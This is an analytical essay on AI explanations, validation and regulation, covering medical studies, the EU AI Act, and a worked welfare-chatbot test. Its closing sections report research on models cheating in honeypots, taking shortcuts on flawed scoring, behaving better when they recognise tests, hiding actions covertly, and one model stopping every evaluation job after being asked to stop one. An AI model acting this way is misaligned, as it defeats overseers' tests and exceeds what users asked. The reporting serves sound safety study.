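*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI explanations affected the accuracy of 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average gain is about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). A trial that reported only this average would support using explanations, even though they made students worse at catching the AI's errors.

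A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests that the effect of AI explanations depends largely on the reader's expertise. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions using an AI prediction, either alone or with various explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the AI would have to be right about 62% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

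The physicians probably owed that result to their training rather than to the explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best when they saw only the prediction. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas laypeople may base their opinion on the explanation. A triage assistant writes to patients, so the results for laypeople are the ones relevant to the hospital.

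Some results favour explanations. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who received only a diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses. The experimenters had left the model's mistakes in, so the gain could have come from catching errors or from accepting more of the good advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing an explanation for a different wrong answer from the model, apparently because the explanation made them think again.

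Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, *First, do NOHARM* found that AI assistance improved their answers, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI. Adding those recommendations would have produced better answers than either the physicians or the AI gave. Since most severe errors are omissions, getting doctors to add a test they missed may matter as much as getting them to reject a wrong one.

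### Does medicine need explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current methods cannot justify an individual decision. A heat map may show that part of a lung affected a classifier's output without showing which feature of that area mattered. People then tend to assume it was the feature a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would instead rely on thorough validation, which tests how well a system performs on patients in many settings.

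The experiments with students and laypeople support the first half of this. An explanation can help someone sort good advice from bad only if bad advice tends to come with worse explanations. Khanna and colleagues attribute their result to AI systems producing equally persuasive explanations whether or not the recommendation is right. The criticism is weaker for experienced physicians, because the explanations in the skin study neither misled nor helped them much. These results don't count against explanations more faithful than the texts and heat maps in the experiments, if somebody can produce them.

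Validation can also miss dangerous errors. Even if a system made no severe errors in 100 cases, its true severe-error rate could still be about 3%. If a validation study tests each question only once, or includes only two emergencies, the hospital could approve a system that is dangerous for the very patients it is worried about. The repeated-query studies found problems without explaining any individual output, and their results support better validation, with many runs, varied wording and separate counts for urgent cases.

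London (2019) adds an argument from ordinary medical practice in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials showed these drugs worked, and London thinks accuracy and reliability should count for more than explanation in AI too.

The comparison with drugs is useful but limited. Patients respond differently to the same drug, and a trial can measure this variation without explaining it, just as repeated runs measure a model's variation. But a drug's composition stays fixed after the trial, while Xiao and colleagues could not verify which version of a model they were using. Kopka and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably better, so results for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. A drug also has a limited list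 of approved uses, whereas patients can type anything into a model. London's argument therefore works best for a hospital that fixes the model version, restricts the model's task and repeats the tests after every change.

Defenders of explanation reply that a system can pass validation by using a shortcut. The classifier that recognised horses by a printed note would have scored well on any test set whose horse pictures carried the note. A triage model could do the same with a phrase that is common in one hospital's records. Testing at another hospital might reveal this, but only if the phrase is less common there.

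This is the strongest reason to keep explanation methods, although it supports engineers using them before release. The medical studies found shortcut-like behaviour without these methods. The ChatGPT Health researchers found the effect of relatives' opinions by changing the input, which required no access to the network, but they had to think of testing that factor first. Attribution scores or samples of written reasoning could suggest other factors to test.

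The last argument is that patients are owed reasons. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations let clinicians judge an output and explain it to patients, which is especially important in poorer countries, where doctors may not have further tests or specialists to check the output against. These doctors do need explanations, but a persuasive wrong one would also do the most damage where no second opinion is available.

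Patients who ask for the reason behind a model's advice could want a medical justification or an account of what caused the output. A medical justification might be that new chest pain in an adult can be a heart attack and needs urgent assessment, which a doctor can check without knowing anything about the network. Current methods can only partly identify the cause of the output. Presenting a justification as the cause would mislead patients, since a model can write a sound justification for advice that it based on something else. Any competent doctor could explain to the family of the man who stayed at home why the advice was wrong, but not why the assistant gave it.

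## What must be explained before release, and what can be shown instead

A doctor can justify good medical advice from a model without explaining the model. The people who approve a system for release may have to do more, because professional codes and the law contain duties to explain AI systems. These duties do not require a complete explanation of an output, and test results can satisfy some of them.

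### What engineers owe the public

Engineering codes put public health, safety and welfare first. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has applied this principle to AI in a position statement. The society calls for AI systems to be transparent, explainable and accountable, so that users can understand how decisions are made. It also calls for rigorous testing before launch, continuous monitoring afterwards, and the same standard of care for every upgrade as for the first version.

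The statement gives no test for whether a system is explainable. If "explainable" meant that an engineer must have a full account of the mechanism, no engineer could approve anything built on a large language model, and it seems unlikely that the society intended that result. The requirement for testing and monitoring is much clearer.

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI cannot be accountable and that the civil engineer remains responsible for protecting the public. An engineer who approves a system that later injures someone therefore can't use the network's complexity as an excuse.

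### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to prepare technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant parts of the amended text. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

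According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide written before the latest amendments, the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The duty applies even if a person made the final decision. It doesn't cover safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which excludes many of the systems civil engineers work on.

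*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The duty to prepare the Annex IV documentation is among the postponed rules, so no one has to comply with it yet.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment left it unchanged. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers only Chapter III. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

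Somebody refused a benefit today may still find the Article 86 right to an explanation hard to use. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need for an explanation. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in service before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly, and gives public authorities' systems until 2 August 2030 to comply. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86. A court might read it more narrowly, but a claimant can't be sure of that.

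### Which question each duty raises

The duties correspond to different questions about an output.

| Duty | Main question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE: explainable AI | mechanism | partial explanations, with their known errors |
| NSPE: testing and monitoring | probability | measured rates of harm |
| Annex IV: general logic | mechanism, in outline | a description of the design |
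| Annex IV: help with interpretation | mechanism | the available tools and how well they work |
| Article 86 | run, for a whole decision | the log and the official's reasons |

Article 86 comes closest to the run question because it concerns one decision about one person. If an official refuses a claim after reading a model's summary of it, the office can explain what the summary contained, how the official used it and which facts decided the claim. It can do this without knowing how the network produced the summary.

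A provider can likewise describe a system's general logic without tracing a circuit. For a chatbot, the description might cover the model and its training, the documents it reads, the sampler's settings and the filters that check its answers. Claims about which parts of the network matter are riskier, because circuit explanations can change with the analyst's choices. Mahale also generated simple statements for affected people. Each statement had only two possible versions, but 39.5% of pairs of analyses still produced different ones. A provider who files such a statement should at least report how often other reasonable analyses contradict it.

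None of these duties comes with an acceptable rate of harm. The people who approve a system have to choose one and defend it.

### A chatbot for welfare benefits

Suppose a city's benefits office wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. It rents a large language model, which reads each question together with pages from the office's guidance. The office expects 200,000 questions a year.

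The staff first list the ways an answer could hurt someone. It could discourage an eligible person from applying, encourage an ineligible person to claim money that the office later takes back, or give the wrong deadline for an appeal. It could also miss an emergency, such as a message from a parent with no food in the house. Caseworkers, welfare advisers and claimants add to the list, but nobody can show that it is complete.

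They then set a limit for each harm before seeing any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a figure one already has. Fewer than 0.5% of answers may wrongly put off an eligible person. That could still affect almost 1,000 people a year, and the office accepts it only because its telephone line makes this mistake more often. The limit for missed emergencies is 0.1% of emergency messages.

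To estimate the rates, the staff take 3,000 different past questions at random and have the chatbot answer each one once. Experienced caseworkers check every answer and find 12 that would put off an eligible person. The estimated rate is 0.4%, which is below the limit, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.65%, so the test hasn't shown that the chatbot meets the limit. The test is even less informative about emergencies, because only 30 of the questions came from people in one. The chatbot handled all 30 correctly, but its failure rate in emergencies could still be almost 10%.

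These figures show how much harm to expect if the questions and the model stay the same, but not whether the harm falls mainly on one group.

### Finding and repairing a fault

When the caseworkers reread the 12 wrong answers, they notice that seven went to students with children, who had sent only 60 of the 3,000 questions. In this city, students generally can't get housing support, but students with children can.

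To check whether being a student makes the difference, the staff take 500 questions from eligible parents and add "I'm a student" to a copy of each. The parents remain eligible, so the advice should stay the same. The chatbot wrongly discourages 2 of the 500 with the original questions and 60 with the altered ones. Random sampling cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the added words must have caused most of it. A student with a child had about a one in eight chance of getting wrong advice, although the overall estimate was below the limit.

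Varying the input in this way shows the causal effect of only the change the staff made. It also doesn't show how to fix the fault, because the chatbot might have processed the guidance incorrectly, failed to use it or never received the right page.

The office can't examine the activations of the model it rents, but the supplier lets staff read the chain of thought and restart the model partway through. Most of the wrong answers contain the sentence "Students cannot claim housing support". Resampling shows that this sentence raises the chance of wrong advice from about 15% to 90%. The staff then check the guidance and find that the page the chatbot reads gives the general rule, while the exception for parents is on another page.

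The staff move the exception next to the rule and repeat the experiment with 500 new pairs of questions. This time the chatbot wrongly puts off only 3 of the students. This is good evidence that the repair works, and it would be just as good if the staff had guessed the cause. The chain of thought saved them time by suggesting where to look, but it doesn't rule out other ways the network could make the same mistake.

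An engineer with access to the activations could also look for a feature that represents students and change it to see whether the advice changes. This might show that the model applies the same wrong rule to other benefits. If the engineer found no such feature, the model might not apply the rule elsewhere, or the search might have missed the feature.

Finally, the staff draw another 3,000 past questions to test the repaired chatbot, because reusing the questions that helped them find the fault would make it look better than it is. The caseworkers find four wrong answers. The upper bound on the error rate is now about 0.3%, which meets the limit. If the error rate for students had stayed at 12%, the office should have stopped the chatbot from answering housing questions, even if the average error rate was acceptable.

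### Limiting the chatbot's job

The evidence on emergencies is still far too weak. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than 0.1% of them, the office would need to test it on about 3,000 emergency messages without a failure. Welfare advisers could write perhaps 600, which would lower the upper bound on the miss rate only to 0.5%, and invented messages might differ from real ones. The office therefore stops relying on the chatbot to recognise emergencies. Instead, the website shows an emergency telephone number above every answer, even when the model misses an emergency, although some people will overlook it.

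The office also adds a separate program that detects answers amounting to "no, you can't claim" and sends those questions to a caseworker. About 15% of answers are of this kind, or 120 per working day, and in tests the program catches 95% of them. At the latest error rate of 4 in 3,000, the chatbot alone would wrongly discourage about 270 people a year from claiming. The program would reduce that number to about 13, provided it catches wrong refusals as often as correct ones.

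The chatbot has no access to the payment system, so it can't stop anyone's payments. Engineers can verify this by checking its permissions, without predicting what the model will write. Landgrebe's proposal to certify AI systems has a similar advantage because it leaves the final step to explicit rules that people can check.

### Monitoring and the decision

Complaints are a poor way to monitor this chatbot, because an eligible person who is wrongly told there is no point in applying will probably believe it and leave without complaining. Caseworkers therefore read 200 randomly chosen answers every week. If the rate of wrong refusals rose to 2%, they would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one in the first week. At 0.5%, the chance would be only 63%. Monitoring covers the questions people actually ask, including kinds that no test contained, but it detects a fault only after the chatbot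 has given bad advice.

The supplier may also replace the model, so the office reruns all its tests before it accepts a new version, as NSPE's position on upgrades would require.

The head of the office approves a six-month trial of the chatbot for answering general questions and encouraging people to apply. Caseworkers handle refusals, and nobody relies on the chatbot in an emergency. The written decision includes the measured rates with their upper bounds, the changes to questions that the staff tested, and the probable cause of the errors about students. It also states that nobody at the office can explain how the network computes its answers. The trial ends early if caseworkers find three wrong refusals in one week's sample, which would be very unlikely at the tested rate.

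If a caseworker later refuses a claim, the office can explain that the chatbot passed on the question and that the caseworker applied a particular rule. This is roughly the explanation Article 86 calls for. If the chatbot's advice led someone not to apply, that person has received no decision, so Article 86 probably gives them no right to an explanation. The assessment before release was the main protection for such people.

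### What developers look for inside their models

Companies that build large models can examine activations directly. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards include alignment assessments, which are checks on whether a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

In April 2026, Anthropic used several interpretability methods to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than its predecessors. *Section 4a*, a summary of that part of the model's card, reports that features for rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model misbehaved. Some were active even when its written reasoning contained no sign of a problem. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary, describes an incident in which a user wanted to stop one evaluation job and the model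 stopped every such job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

A feature's label can be wrong, so *White-Box Interpretability* also reports tests in which researchers changed the activations. They added vectors, or directions in the activations, that represent emotions. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. Probably nobody would have guessed this from reading the model's answers.

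Another tool was a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions can include made-up details, so the researchers gave weight to a concept only if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens. This helps against random mistakes, but it would help much less if the tool tended to repeat the same mistake.

Anthropic used similar methods in later cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it interprets the model's internal activity during reckless actions as awareness that the actions are transgressive. By contrast, it found that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflected its later actions well. A developer therefore has to check for each model how far its chain of thought can be trusted.

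It is harder to tell how much these findings changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check before its own staff could use the model in tools such as its coding agent. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen kinds of test, including one that replayed a week of real requests from inside the company. The team found no coherent harmful goals but didn't dismiss the remaining risk.

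Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the overall rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". In these cards, interpretability mostly affected how researchers read the results of other tests, while observed incidents changed the rating.

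OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and auditing by people who try to provoke failures. It has no separate heading for interpretability. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two incidents involving its agents.

### When a model recognises a test

Much of the recent interpretability work in system cards tries to find out whether a model can tell that it is in a test. If it can, and behaves better as a result, the test underestimates how often it will cause harm in use. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests. If r₁ is its rate of harm in those tests and r₂ its rate in the others, the measured rate is

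r = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₂

If the model recognises 80% of tests and causes no harm in them, a measured rate of 0.4% means r₂ is 2%. The rate in real use should be close to r₂, which is five times the measured rate. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.4% more precisely. If the model recognised every test, the result would contain no information about r₂.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a test with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

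Fable 5.2 had also cheated very little in most of peralice's other honeypots. But it took shortcuts in an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. This suggests that it did well in the honeypots partly because it recognised them as tests. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

Training against bad behaviour can create the same problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports joint work with OpenAI on covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Training lowered the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think that recognising the tests probably explains part of the improvement. A rise of 2.2 percentage points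 seems too small to explain most of a 12.6-point fall, though it leaves out any runs in which the model recognised the test without writing so.

Activations can reveal some of the other runs. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of tests and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the evidence connects the model's recognition of the test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored this high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic had reported 29% for Mythos Preview, but that figure can't be compared with these because it counted transcripts in which the model internally considered that it might be in a test.

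As cheema objects, the card contains little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic published something close to the formula's a, but not r₁ or r₂. If recognition had prevented all harm in 43% of the tests, the rate in the other tests would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. This correction is modest, but it assumes that the tools found every case of recognition and that the recognised tests were no more likely than the rest to provoke bad behaviour.

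Researchers can estimate how a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes this experiment on a model released after Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers inhibited one vector that represented testing, misaligned behaviour increased moderately and the model wrote less often that it was in a test. Inhibiting other vectors, including random ones, had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that recognition had been improving the model's test results. It doesn't give the exact rate of misaligned behaviour in real use, because the intervention may have left some recognition in place or changed something else.

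A developer can instead make tests harder to recognise, as Williams and colleagues did by replaying real conversations. OpenAI considers replaying conversations better for estimating the range of problems users are likely to meet, and targeted tests better for very rare problems. The benefits office needs little extra work to make its tests harder to recognise, because its test questions came from real people. An emergency message written by an adviser might be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

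### How much a low rating means

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the later report was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

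Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this risk by arguing that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that known faults are unlikely to do much harm, and that a severe unknown fault affecting the models' behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a fault did exist. The report also acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

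In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

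The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require explaining the mechanism, so it is attractive when explanations are poor. It works for the benefits chatbot because the office controls what the chatbot can access, and even a more capable model couldn't reach the payment system. Anthropic's version is less secure because each new model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a report might give a more dangerous model the same rating.
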